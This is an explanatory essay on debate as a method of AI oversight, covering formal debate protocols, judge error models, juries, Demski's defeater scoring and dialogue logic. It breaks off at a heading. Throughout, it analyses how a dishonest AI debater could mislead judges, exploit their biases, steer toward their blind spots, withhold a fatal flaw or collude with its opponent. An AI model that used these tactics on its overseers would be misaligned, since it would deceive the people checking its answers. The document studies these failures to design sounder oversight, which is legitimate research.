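Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, deals with obfuscation by requiring the full argument. The judge is an algorithm, called the verifier, that can consult an oracle. The oracle represents human judgement and answers any question in one step. If the correct answer is yes, an honest Alice must win with probability at least *c*, which is above one half, whatever Bob does. If the correct answer is no, a dishonest Alice must win against an honest Bob with probability at most *s*, which is below one half. Both conditions must hold even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power.

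In the simplest version, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. Cross-examination lets the verifier question separate copies of the debaters and read only selected parts of the transcript. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, while the number of human judgements does not depend on T.

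People disagree, so a second protocol treats human judgement as random. At each step, Alice states the probability that the next output is 1, given the earlier outputs it depends on. The debaters then draw that output together. Each asks a copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. The output is 1 if the result is no larger than Alice's probability. Neither debater can control the draw alone, so Alice can't pick noise that suits her, which she could do when halving a simulation.

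If Bob thinks one of Alice's probabilities is wrong, he stops the debate. The verifier then samples human judgement on that step many times, and Bob wins if Alice's probability is too far off. If Bob never stops the debate, the verifier accepts the final output.

For example, a researcher might ask whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice reviews the literature and leaves out a study, saying there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters judge whether the study has a clear flaw. Alice wins if the share who say it does is close enough to 75%.

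Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that shifting every oracle probability by at most some amount shifts the probability of the final answer by less than K times that amount. Under this assumption, the number of human judgements grows with K² and does not depend on the length of the computation. The honest side wins with a probability of at least 3/5, and repeating the debate can raise that probability. The constants are far from practical, however. With K = 1, the published formula gives 192 × 150² × log 100 samples of a single disputed judgement, or about 20 million if the logarithm is natural.

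The protocol makes Bob's silence informative because he can check each of Alice's steps with about as much work as it takes to write it. But Alice has to spell out everything. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes software. The system would have to document how and why every piece of code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

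Doubly-efficient debate also assumes that careful human judgement of every step would lead to the right answer, and that the debaters can predict those judgements very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) leave open whether debate would still work if the oracle were wrong about some questions. Once the system is in use, no human judges the debate, and users trust Alice's output as long as Bob raises no objection.

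### Putting probabilities on subclaims

Prover–estimator debate, the protocol from 2025, is meant to deal with obfuscation without requiring the whole argument. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Each round has three moves:

1. Alice breaks a claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice chooses one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.

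The debate then continues on that subclaim until it reaches a question that a person can answer. Alice chooses the subclaim and Bob only supplies probabilities, whereas in earlier protocols the opponent chose which subclaim to dispute.

The verifier gives Alice a payoff between −1 and 1, and gives Bob the negative of it. Alice has to show that one of Bob's probabilities is wrong, so Bob no longer has to name the false step, and he wins if neither of them can find an error.

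In the logic example, Bob could express his uncertainty about which step is wrong by giving even odds to both "A" and "if A, then F". Alice must then improve on these figures. One of them is too low, but she doesn't know whether A is true either, so she can't expect to gain by guessing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that for any fixed strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob whose probabilities she can't tell from the truth and who needs only modestly more computation than she does. They construct him by repeatedly playing Alice against herself, which requires her strategy to be fixed first. They therefore analyse a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other chooses the best response to it.

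The protocol makes it harder for an honest Alice to defend a true argument, because Bob can attack it by slightly understating many probabilities. Suppose a proof needs all of its 100 steps to be right. If Bob gives each step an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole proof has only a 37% chance, even though none of his figures is off by more than one percentage point.

An argument that needs only a majority of its evidence to be right is much more robust. If nine independent tests each have an 80% chance of giving the right result, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If Bob lowers each chance to 75%, the majority is still right about 95% of the time.

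To rule out delicate arguments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduce (ε, ρ)-stability, a condition under which an argument's validity can't depend on arbitrarily small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. They prove two results for questions where both "yes" and "no" have proofs that a computer can check with the help of human judgement:

- **Completeness:** an honest Alice with a stable argument, whose subclaims she can solve, can always win against a dishonest Bob.
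- **Soundness:** an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, using similar computing power, even if her argument is unstable and obfuscated.

Without stability, a true argument can lose, but a false one still shouldn't win on average. The long honest arguments in the physics debates might well be unstable, since an error in any of their many steps could undermine them.

In software, Alice might make her argument stable by supplying many tests of a program. Bob could doubt any single test and still find it likely that the program works, as in the example of the nine tests. This kind of voting can make an unstable argument stable, but only if the evidence is sufficiently independent. If all nine tests contain the same mistake, their agreement adds nothing. When Alice uses voting to obtain stability, safety therefore also depends on independence, which the protocol doesn't check.

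The proof also assumes that the human answers at the end of the debate are correct. Training still has to find a Bob as good as the one in the proof. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which proposes a newer protocol, describes the prover–estimator approach as progress on the obfuscated arguments problem rather than a solution.

### How much the judge has to read

A judge's time is limited even when the debaters can find every flaw. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits the judge must read, counting both the original input and the debaters' messages, to decide a question correctly.

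Their main method, a form of cross-examination, represents a computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each take two bits and output one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. If the circuit has *s* gates, the verifier reads log₂ *s* bits to learn which gate Bob means, then three more for the gate's output and two inputs. For the list of 1,024 numbers, Alice would similarly write down all 1,023 additions at once, and Bob would point to a wrong one.

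The general theorem is that debate can decide a question with a number of queries proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input, exactly when the question is in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with a polynomial amount of advice for each input length. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the verifier needs at least log₂ *n* queries. Choosing queries at random barely helps, because the verifier still needs at least log₂ *n* − 3 to keep its error rate to one third.

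Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that an input of a million bits requires only about 20 queries, however complex the question. That figure is log₂ of a million, the minimum for an answer that depends on every bit, but their general upper bound is log *n* multiplied by a factor that depends on the question. For a circuit with a trillion gates, the method above takes about 43 queries.

In this model, the verifier reads one bit per query and never misreads it. A person deciding whether a study has a flaw has a much harder task. The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it does not address obfuscation. If Bob can't find the faulty gate, Alice's false answer stands, no matter how few bits the judge had to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list limited debaters, verifiers whose workings the debaters can't inspect, and questions about human values as open problems. They also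 ask whether debates between real language models scale this way.

### When a good answer does not persuade the judge

These proofs hold only if the judge is right, at least on average, about the small question at the end of the debate. Real judges make mistakes that a debater can predict. In one experiment in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater used an argument designed to exploit a bias, and 62% of the 196 judges who saw that debate and explained their decisions sided with that debater. Model judges' errors can also be one-sided. Elasky and colleagues found that in 14 of the 20 conditions they examined, at least 70% of judges' errors came from wrongly endorsing a solution.

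Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, tries to allow for judges' errors in the theory of debate. He represents human judgement as a function H that maps a question to an answer, possibly with some randomness. Earlier theory assumes a long procedure that would give a safe result if people answered every question in it, and uses debate to avoid running it in full. That procedure already has to cope with human error, which Irving thinks is a lot to ask. It can repeat a question to average out random mistakes, but if people are consistently wrong about a question, it has to find other questions that avoid the problem.

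Irving instead assumes that people make few errors, but that nobody knows where those errors are. Formally, H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ. (This ε is unrelated to the one in the stability condition.) Irving then gives Bob a new power, called Bob rejection. Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of questions under μ, and whenever a human is asked a marked question during the debate, Bob can replace the answer with anything he likes.

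For example, suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can mark 100 of them. If Alice's case depends on one human judgement, Bob marks that question and wins. If her case rests on 600 judgements that all support her, and she needs at least 400, she can still win because Bob can reverse only 100. With debaters of unlimited ability, Irving says, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any fraction ε of questions. Bob's interference represents the worst set of human errors that the assumption allows.

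The choice of μ, the distribution of questions on which errors are measured, matters as much as the size of the error rate ε. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer the debate towards that 1%. A judge who was 99% accurate in everyday use could be wrong in almost every debate. Developers can instead measure errors on the questions that trained debaters produce, since they can always observe those questions. But they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

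Bob's rule may also be far too large to write down. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, named Cliff, at the start of the debate. Anyone can ask Cliff whether he would reject a given question, and he returns to his saved state after each answer so he can't adapt during the debate. The protocol first tests Cliff on random questions from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many. Alice and Bob then debate, and Bob can set the answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

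Cliff may have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving doesn't know how to avoid this. Building Cliff's rule gradually is difficult because questions in different branches of the argument can overlap. It is also unclear how well the protocol works when the debaters have limited computing power.

In the comments, Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, asked how anyone would decide what ε should be. Many of the questions people would most want a human judge to answer have no known correct answer, so researchers can't count the judge's mistakes in an experiment. Irving replied that a larger team with more expertise and time can sometimes provide better answers to compare with, though this also requires knowing μ, which is hard. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. He admitted that this second option "isn't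 amazing". It gives roughly the largest ε that still allows useful work, which may be lower than the rate at which people actually make mistakes.

Wei Dai also doubted that many important questions would have such robust arguments. He imagined replacing the human judge with an oracle that knows whether any computer program eventually stops. If the debate were about one particular program, Bob could reject every oracle answer relevant to it while rejecting only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers about all programs. Alice would have little chance of winning unless she could prove her claim without the oracle. Irving's reply dealt only with how to set ε.

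Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, wanted a more detailed account of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or stressed, and manipulation can push their mistakes in a chosen direction. Irving's model could treat each wording of a question as a separate question, which would cover some kinds of manipulation. But debaters choose the wording, so the problem of which distribution to use comes up again.

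A correct answer can also leave the judge with a misleading impression. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes how framing can influence people's interpretation of true evidence, even when they reach the right verdict. Since ε measures only wrong answers, it would not include this influence.

### Replacing one judge with a jury

Voudouris, Witte and Akata made a theoretical case for juries in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). A dishonest debater can win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, but if several judges have different weaknesses, an argument that fools one may not fool the others, and a majority vote can still reach the right verdict. Carro, Mester and colleagues summarise this argument and test parts of it in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

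If each of five judges is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If all five make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single judge.

*SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for cases in between. For K judges with error rate ε and average correlation ρ between their errors, the variance of the panel's error is proportional to

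ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

If five judges each err 20% of the time, the variance of the share who err is 0.032 when their errors are independent, 0.096 when the correlation between errors is 0.5, and 0.16 when the errors are identical. At a correlation of 0.5, the variance never falls below 0.08, however many judges join the panel. The best three-model panel in the study was right only slightly more often than the best single model (89.61% against 89.55%) because the strongest judges shared most of their mistakes.

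Voudouris and colleagues predict the same problem for juries in debate, where judges with a shared bias would confirm each other's errors. They leave open how to use the judges' stated confidence, how to make juries diverse, whether judges should discuss a case before voting, and whether to mix people with AI models. The case for juries therefore rests on weaker assumptions about each judge than the earlier proofs do, but on stronger assumptions about how the judges differ.

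Choosing different judges is not enough if debaters can search for errors the judges share. Suppose five judges are each wrong about 1% of a million questions, and their errors are independent. One judge would be wrong about 10,000 questions, while a majority of the five would be wrong about roughly ten. A debater who can steer the debate to one of those ten still wins. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues consider it crucial to test juries on the worst claims an adversary could reach, as well as on average. Carro and colleagues assigned their debaters fixed statements to defend, so they measured only average performance.

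## Defeaters and rewards for conceding

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski relies on the debaters to correct the judge's errors, whereas a jury tries to reduce errors by adding judges. He assumes that bad arguments will sometimes fool the judge, but that the judge will see the mistake once someone explains it. His scheme rewards debaters for supplying these explanations and, when they have none, penalizes them less for conceding than for lying.

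### From bad options to bad arguments

The idea began as a hypothesis about human values. *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* (Armstrong, 2019) asks whether a world could be bad in a way that nobody could explain to us. A "hellworld" is a world that is very bad by human standards, though it might look wonderful at first. An indescribable one seems possible because people can understand only a limited set of descriptions, and fewer still without their values changing. A powerful AI system could presumably build a hellworld whose bad parts were too complicated to describe.

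Armstrong then asks whether a trustworthy AI system could at least summarise what was wrong. It could always say "it's an indescribable hellworld", but that is a bare assertion, and people learn something from it only because Armstrong has stipulated that the system is trustworthy. He thinks the system could also name the value that the world violates and the part of the procedure that produced that value, because human values come from people through some procedure for working out what those values are. He finds it hard to see how a world could violate human values at all if nobody could ever say, even roughly, which value it violated.

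Demski uses "defeater" to mean an explanation of why an option is bad. If every sufficiently bad option has one, a person with a reliable source of defeaters could at least avoid the worst options. Demski considers this hypothesis plausible but not clearly true or false.

Finding a reliable source is the hard part. Armstrong strongly doubted that anyone would build a trustworthy system, and thought that doing so would probably solve the wider problem of AI safety. Developers could instead reward a system for convincing people that options are bad, but it might learn to produce clever objections to every option, including good ones. The training signal would not distinguish real defeaters from pseudo-defeaters, which convince the judge that an argument fails when it does not.

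Demski therefore extends the hypothesis from options to arguments. He assumes that every bad argument has a defeater. A bad defeater is itself a bad argument, so it has a defeater too, and so on. Suppose a critic attacks a sound bridge design by claiming that the steel will rust. If the claim is wrong, someone can explain why, perhaps by pointing out that the steel has a protective coating. If the critic then falsely claims that the coating will wash off, someone can explain why that is wrong too.

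One commenter pointed out that this requires more than Armstrong's hypothesis does. Someone must be able to describe the flaw simply, and the judge must also see that the description fits the argument. A judge may understand what it means for a study to confuse cause and effect but be unable to tell whether a particular study does so, in which case even a correct defeater is a bare assertion to that judge.

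Another commenter imagined a debate in which each convincing reply takes twice as long to explain as the last, starting at 10 minutes. The tenth would take about 85 hours. The judge would run out of time to hear the defeater for a bad argument, even if every bad argument had one.

A defeater for bad answers may also fail to protect people from bad decisions. If someone asks only how much a policy would improve a certain measure, both debaters might agree on an accurate figure and never mention a disastrous side effect. A third commenter thought debaters would need a reward for challenging the question itself.

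### Points for defeating an argument

In Demski's game, one debater makes a proposal and the two then take turns. The debate ends when neither has more to say, and it may also end at random after any turn. After each turn, the judge rates the new statement on the assumption that nobody will defeat it later:

- A debater who gives an apparently decisive defeater of the previous argument gains 1 point, and the opponent loses 2.
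- A debater who concedes, or says something unconvincing, gains nothing.

In Demski's example, a person finds a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. One AI system recommends buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests bringing doughnuts to work instead. The judge accepts the objection, so the second system gains 1 point and the first loses 2. The first replies that a friend, Sally, would take the kitten, and that the person's health-conscious colleagues would barely touch the doughnuts. The judge accepts this too, and the second system concedes. Both finish on −1, but both would have scored 0 if the second had conceded immediately.

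The kitten wins largely on bare assertions. The first system gives no reason for buying a kitten and no evidence that Sally would take it. Unless the judge knows Sally, the only support for the claim about her is the system's assertion and the opponent's concession.

If both debaters are honest and the debate is likely to continue, a debater who uses a pseudo-defeater gains 1 point and then loses 2, so a debater with no true reply does better to concede. Because points accumulate, a debater who has lied once has no extra reason to lie again. Its earlier losses are fixed, and the next turn has the same payoffs as any other. If the judge instead gives one verdict at the end, a debater caught in a lie may as well attack every honest argument for a slim chance of winning.

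Demski saw another advantage in letting both sides be honest. If developers had a tool that could detect lying inside a neural network, they could penalise either debater for lying. In ordinary debate, one side is supposed to defend a worse answer, so the penalty might stop that side from learning to play. But the advantage would disappear if the rules made both debaters propose an answer before conceding, because the second might have to lie when the first had already given the best answer.

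### When a pseudo-defeater pays

Demski set the penalty at 2 because a debate can end just after a lie, before anyone has replied. This calculation uses his payoffs and ignores everything after the opponent's next turn. Let *p* be the chance that the debate ends at once, and *q* the chance that, if it continues, the opponent refutes the pseudo-defeater to the judge's satisfaction.

A debater whose pseudo-defeater convinces the judge gains 1 point immediately and later loses 2 with probability (1 − *p*)*q*. The expected value is therefore

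1 − 2(1 − *p*)*q*,

compared with 0 for conceding. With a penalty of 1, it would be 1 − (1 − *p*)*q*. If the debate has a 10% chance of ending after each turn, the values are:

| Chance of refutation, *q* | Value with a penalty of 2 | Value with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.62 | +0.19 |
| 70% | −0.26 | +0.37 |
| 50% | +0.10 | +0.55 |
| 20% | +0.64 | +0.82 |

With a penalty of 2, a debater should concede if the chance of refutation is above about 56%, and use the pseudo-defeater if it is lower. With a penalty of 1, a pseudo-defeater is always worth using, because even certain refutation leaves an average gain of 0.1. A penalty of 2 also fails to deter lying if the debate is more likely to end than to continue.

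The payoffs therefore deter a false assertion only if refutation is likely to succeed. This gives debaters a reason to prefer claims that nobody can check. If neither the judge nor the opponent can find out what Sally thinks of kittens, the chance of refutation may be closer to 20% than to 90%. A more detailed lie would give the opponent more to attack. But the uncheckable claim must still convince the judge, because an unconvincing statement earns nothing.

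A much larger penalty could deter lying, but it could also discourage honest debaters from exposing lies. If refutation works only 10% of the time, the penalty would have to be above 11 points to deter lying. The same penalty applies when a dishonest opponent talks the judge out of a true defeater. With a penalty of 12 points, an honest debater would lose points on average by exposing a lie unless the judge was talked out of the defeater less than about 9% of the time. No penalty can encourage honest refutations and discourage false ones unless the honest ones are more likely to survive than the false ones.

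Demski reaches a similar conclusion with a rougher argument. A debater who exposes a lie can gain 1 point but risks losing 2, so exposing it is worthwhile only if a successful refutation is about twice as likely as a successful dishonest reply. For this to hold in every debate, the easiest lie would have to be more than twice as hard to make convincing as the hardest true refutation. Demski calls this "sketchy math". He thinks the incentives favour honesty somewhat if judges can usually tell truth from lies, but lying could still be a good strategy where lies are easy.

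### Conceding to avoid a loss

The payoffs that encourage a liar to concede can also keep an honest debater quiet. In the comments, Shah described a first debater who lies and a second who knows a true defeater. If the second expects the liar to answer with a convincing pseudo-defeater, it may concede and let the lie stand. For example, if the debate has a 10% chance of ending before the liar can answer, and the answer has a 70% chance of succeeding, presenting the true defeater has an expected payoff of −0.26. Demski replied, "You're right, that's really bad." He said that the chance of a successful dishonest reply would have to be below 50% in every case, which he considered a demanding requirement.

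Demski says that if debaters can always find a pseudo-defeater, the game resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but if both betray, both do worse than if neither does. Here a debater can gain 1 point by making the opponent lose 2. Unlike players in a prisoner's dilemma, debaters take turns and can resign at any time to stop losing points, so a debater who doesn't trust its opponent may do best to resign immediately.

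The second debater may therefore concede immediately either because it has no true objection, as when both debaters are honest, or because the risk of pseudo-defeaters deters it from raising one. In both cases, the transcript shows only a proposal followed by a concession. Short debates also give the system little practice at refuting lies.

Demski acknowledged that his game may have several equilibria. Honesty is one of them even if every statement has a pseudo-defeater, because an honest opponent concedes to true objections and refutes false ones. Against a mixture of honest and dishonest opponents, true statements may be as open to attack as lies. He did not claim to know how to train debaters to reach the honest equilibrium.

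He did suggest why it might be possible. A statement's payoff depends only on how the judge rates it and the reply that follows, so developers could train debaters to respond to the current position without planning many moves ahead. Opening statements might become honest first, because the next turn would expose many lies. Replies could then become honest for the same reason, and so on through the rest of the debate.

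A researcher who had helped design OpenAI's debate rules doubted that the judge could avoid assuming honesty. If the judge can't trust claims deep in a debate, many of them are presumably false, and a few false claims can ruin a large argument. Demski answered by distinguishing two standards of honesty. The weaker standard counts a statement as honest if no single honest reply would make the judge disbelieve it. The stronger one requires the statement to survive a debate of many steps.

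A judge who expects only the weaker standard can believe a lorry route but not a total for 512 numbers, because a single reply can expose an error in the route but not in the total. Demski hoped that training could establish the weaker standard, and that developers could then freeze the system and let the judge consult it while they trained the next version. With its help, the judge could recognise subtler defeaters and so trust more kinds of claims. The plan requires the earlier version to be reliable, and Demski had no training method to ensure that.

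### Kovařík's case for opposed rewards

Earlier in 2020, Kovařík had argued in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* that debate needs zero-sum rewards, where one debater's gain is always the other's loss. He starts with one AI system that earns a reward whenever people like its answer. Its answers might have hidden flaws, so he adds a copy of the system to look for them. The copy gets the reward if it finds something that looks like a flaw, and the original gets it otherwise. But some apparent flaws aren't real, so the original needs a chance to reply, and the result is a debate.

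Kovařík worries about well-meant changes, such as penalising both debaters if the debate is inconclusive. Suppose a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. Kovařík says the debater will speak up if confusion leads to a draw, but not if it makes both sides lose.

The example's numbers are consistent if the debater starts with a 50% chance of winning and the 5% means a rise to 55% when the judge isn't confused. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, staying silent is then worth 0.5. Speaking up gives a 49.5% chance of winning (90% of 55%) and a 10% chance of confusing the judge. If confusion leads to a draw, speaking up is worth 0.545, so the debater speaks. If confusion makes both sides lose, speaking up is worth 0.495, so the debater stays silent about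 a fatal flaw.

More generally, if the debaters' combined reward can vary, they share an interest in keeping it high. Under Demski's payoffs, each apparent defeater adds 1 point to one debater's score and takes 2 from the other's, so the pair loses a point. Two debaters who wanted the best combined score would never refute each other.

Demski agreed that a penalty for confusing debates could discourage honest objections, and that the wider criticism was relevant to his game outside the honest equilibrium. When the OpenAI researcher raised the same worry about collusion, Demski replied that it treated the training process too much like a person. In a prisoner's dilemma, a system trained only on its immediate payoff learns to defect, even though both players would do better by cooperating. He accepted that a system might develop its own goals and collude to pursue them, but thought developers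 would need other methods to prevent that.

Zero-sum rewards do not rule out cooperation either. One commenter on Kovařík's post imagined two debaters, one rewarded if a person presses a button and the other rewarded if the person doesn't. Training instead gives the first the goal of getting a finger on the button, and the second the goal of keeping current from flowing through it. They could cooperate to achieve both goals by persuading the person to cut the wire and then press the button. Kovařík replied that developers need to solve this kind of problem for any advanced AI system, and that his argument assumed they had done so.

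Debaters may also disagree about the facts. If one person thinks a sweet is chocolate and their enemy thinks it is poison, both will be happy for the first person to eat it. Kovařík thought that using two copies of the same system would eliminate most of these cases.

### The last word under zero-sum scoring

Shah doubted that Demski's unequal payoffs were necessary. Under ordinary scoring, the judge gives +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser at the end. Demski worried that under this scoring, a debater with no honest reply would keep arguing, because conceding means certain defeat. The debater could make a false objection, the opponent could refute it, and they could continue this way until the debate stopped. If the last speaker wins, the dishonest debater might have an even chance of winning.

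Demski also considered a zero-sum score after every turn, where a successful objection gives the objector 1 point and takes 1 from the opponent. A false objection that the opponent then refuted would bring no net loss, so it would do as well as conceding, and better if the opponent had any chance of missing the refutation. This is why he made the penalty larger than the reward.

Shah replied that a dishonest debater's persistence matters only if it wins the debate. As with his finite tree of questions, the honest debater wins if every chain of objections ends, within the time allowed, at a true statement that has no convincing false reply. Honesty is then the only equilibrium under zero-sum scoring. If the chains never end, dishonest play is also an equilibrium. If most chains end but some don't, honesty is usually the better strategy, though lying can sometimes do equally well.

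Demski accepted the argument on that assumption but doubted that the chains would end. He thought it safer to assume that a sufficiently intelligent opponent could find a convincing objection to anything, true or false. Shah agreed that honesty might then be only a weak equilibrium, in which debaters have no particular reason to be honest or dishonest. He added, and Demski agreed, that no scoring rule could fix this, because if every statement has a defeater that convinces the judge, debaters cannot learn from the game which statements are true, and honesty cannot be the only equilibrium.

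Lies might still be harder to find than true refutations during training, even if convincing lies always exist. A system that had learned to argue honestly might try a slightly dishonest argument, lose, and return to honesty. To gain by lying, it would have to become a skilled liar almost at once. Shah accepted that such a difference in difficulty could support the claim that debate leads to honest behaviour in practice.

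But this defence gave Demski little reason to prefer his own scoring. Ordinary scoring may be good enough if lies are hard to find, because dishonest debaters then can't keep arguing forever. If lies are easy to find, the larger penalty may silence honest debaters. He added a note to *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* conceding that he had given little argument for non-zero-sum scoring. In the comments, he said that spelling out his reasoning had somewhat reduced his confidence in debate.

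The discussion leaves the hypothesis about defeaters standing as an assumption, with no experiment behind it.

### Defeaters in philosophy and logic

Philosophers used the idea of a defeater long before AI debate. John Pollock distinguished two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a conclusion is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports it. Suppose someone concludes that a vase is red because it looks red. A catalogue that describes the vase as white would be a rebutting defeater. Learning that the vase is under a red lamp would be an undercutting defeater, because a white vase would look red there too.

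A bare assertion is harder to attack in one respect, because it gives no reason for an opponent to undermine. If someone says only that the vase is red, pointing out the red lamp is no objection, because the speaker hasn't relied on how the vase looks. The opponent must find evidence that the vase is some other colour or persuade the judge to count the lack of a reason against the speaker.

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) gives a more abstract account that covers one of Pollock's logics as a special case. Dung represents a dispute as a pair (*AR*, *attacks*), where *AR* is a set of arguments and *attacks* lists which arguments attack which. The content of an argument plays no part, so a bare assertion and a long proof can have the same status.

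A set of arguments *S* defends an argument if every attacker of that argument is attacked by a member of *S*. The argument is then acceptable with respect to *S*. A cautious reasoner can start by accepting every argument that has no attackers, then add the arguments that the accepted set defends, and repeat until there is nothing to add. For a finite dispute, the result is the grounded extension.

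Dung's example is a quarrel between two people, I and A, whose countries are at war. They disagree about who is to blame for the lack of negotiations:

1. I says that A's government is to blame because it doesn't recognise I's government.
2. A replies that I's government doesn't recognise A's government either.
3. I answers that A's government is a terrorist government.

The first two arguments attack each other, and the third attacks the second. Nothing attacks the third, so the reasoner accepts it. The third defends the first against its only attacker, so the reasoner accepts the first too. Logicians call this reinstatement, because the third restores an argument that was under attack. The grounded extension contains both of I's arguments, and A loses.

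Speaker I has offered no evidence that A's government is a terrorist government, but wins the quarrel because nobody attacks the claim. The framework therefore has its own form of default acceptance, since an argument with no attackers has nothing to be defended against and counts as acceptable whatever its content.

A bare denial can be just as powerful. Suppose A replies, "No, it isn't," and this denial and I's accusation attack each other. Every argument now has an attacker, so the cautious reasoner has no unattacked argument to start from and accepts none of them. I no longer wins, even though neither speaker has provided any evidence.

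Dung presents the theory as an account of the saying "The one who has the last word laughs best". For example, in a chain where each reply attacks only the statement before it, the grounded extension includes the original claim if there are ten replies but not if there are eleven. If the chain never ends, every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty.

A less cautious reasoner can still choose a side in an endless chain of replies. Dung defines a preferred extension as a largest possible set of arguments that don't attack one another and that together defend every member. The endless chain has two preferred extensions, one containing the original claim and every second reply, and the other containing the remaining replies. Both are equally well defended. Shah similarly found that honest and dishonest play could both be equilibria when every statement had a defeater.

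In Dung's framework the list of attacks is given in advance, while a debate judge has to decide which objections succeed. If the judge accepts a pseudo-defeater, the wrong attack goes on the list and the rest of the reasoning follows from it. The framework also has no separate move for asking "Why?", so someone who wants a reason for the terrorism claim can only add another argument that attacks it.

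## When an unchallenged statement binds the listener

Dung's framework records which arguments attack which, but not who has asserted or granted what. The philosopher Charles Hamblin had introduced a way to record this 25 years earlier, in his book *Fallacies* (1970), by giving each speaker in a dialogue a commitment store. In his main system, a speaker's statement also enters the listener's store unless the listener objects. This rule is the closest formal counterpart to a concession forced by bare assertion.

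### What a commitment store records

A commitment store is a list of the statements a participant has made or accepted and not withdrawn. *Computational Uses of Philosophical Dialogue Theories* (Moore and Hobbes, 1996) compares it to a slate that everyone can read.

The list is public because rules such as "don't challenge what you have already accepted" work only if both sides can tell what each has accepted, and neither can observe the other's beliefs. The list therefore need not match what a participant believes. Prakken gives the example of an accused person who maintains his innocence in court while knowing that he is guilty.

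Hamblin deliberately left belief out of his theory. Jim Mackenzie, who joined Hamblin's seminar in 1968 and later designed his own dialogue system, recalls in *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About* (2011) that Hamblin preferred the word "accepted" to "believed" and gave inner states no part in the theory. Moore and Hobbes see this as useful for computing, because a machine can take part in an argument without anyone having to decide whether it believes anything.

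A store also leaves out most of what follows from its contents. Someone's store can contain "every car with an airbag is safe" and "Paul's car has an airbag" without containing "Paul's car is safe". *Arresting Circles in Formal Dialogues* (Woods and Walton, 1978) reports that Hamblin considered requiring each store to be consistent but rejected the idea, because speakers would then have to notice even very remote consequences of what they had said. He allowed particular systems to add the most immediate consequences.

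In "Mathematical Models of Dialogue" (1971), Hamblin defined a dialogue system by the set of dialogues it permits. For example, if a dialogue continues after a question, the next event must be an answer from another participant. For some very simple systems, he showed how to work out from the permitted dialogues which utterances are statements, questions or retractions. On this view, an utterance counts as a statement because of its role in the dialogue, including its effect on the commitment stores. Whoever writes the rules therefore decides whether a statement binds the listener.

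### One turn to object in Hamblin's system

Woods and Walton set out the rules of the system in *Fallacies*. Two players, White and Black, take turns, and both begin with certain axioms in their stores, which they can neither challenge nor retract. The moves affect the stores as follows:

- Stating S adds S to the speaker's store. It also adds S to the listener's store, unless the listener's next move is to deny S, say "no commitment to S" or ask "Why S?"
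- Saying "no commitment to S" removes S from the speaker's own store. One such move can cover any number of statements.
- Asking "Why S?" adds S to the store of the person asked, unless that person replies by denying S or disclaiming commitment to it.
- Asking "S or T?" adds the statement "S or T" to the asker's store. It also adds it to the store of the person asked, unless that person replies by denying the statement or disclaiming commitment to it.
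- Saying "Resolve S" changes neither store, but the other player must then give up either S or its negation.

The listener therefore has one turn to avoid becoming committed to a statement. A denial or disclaimer prevents the commitment, but a challenge only suspends it until the listener accepts the speaker's reasons, "explicitly or tacitly". Suppose Paul says that his car is safe and Olga immediately asks why. He replies that it has an airbag, and that if it has an airbag then it is safe. If Olga then changes the subject, she becomes committed to both of these statements and to the original claim.

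A listener who misses the first chance to object can still withdraw the commitment later by openly retracting the statement. Hamblin also considered a rule that a player may ask "Why S?" only if S is in the other player's store and not in the player's own. Under this rule, Olga would have to say "no commitment to S" before asking for reasons, but she could do both in the same turn.

Questions can bind people in the same way. If Olga asks whether Paul's car failed its inspection in May or in June, and Paul answers "in May", both are committed to the claim that it failed in one of those months. Paul could have avoided this commitment by denying the claim or disclaiming commitment to it, but Olga is committed either way because she asked the question.

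### Immediate commitment in Mackenzie's DC

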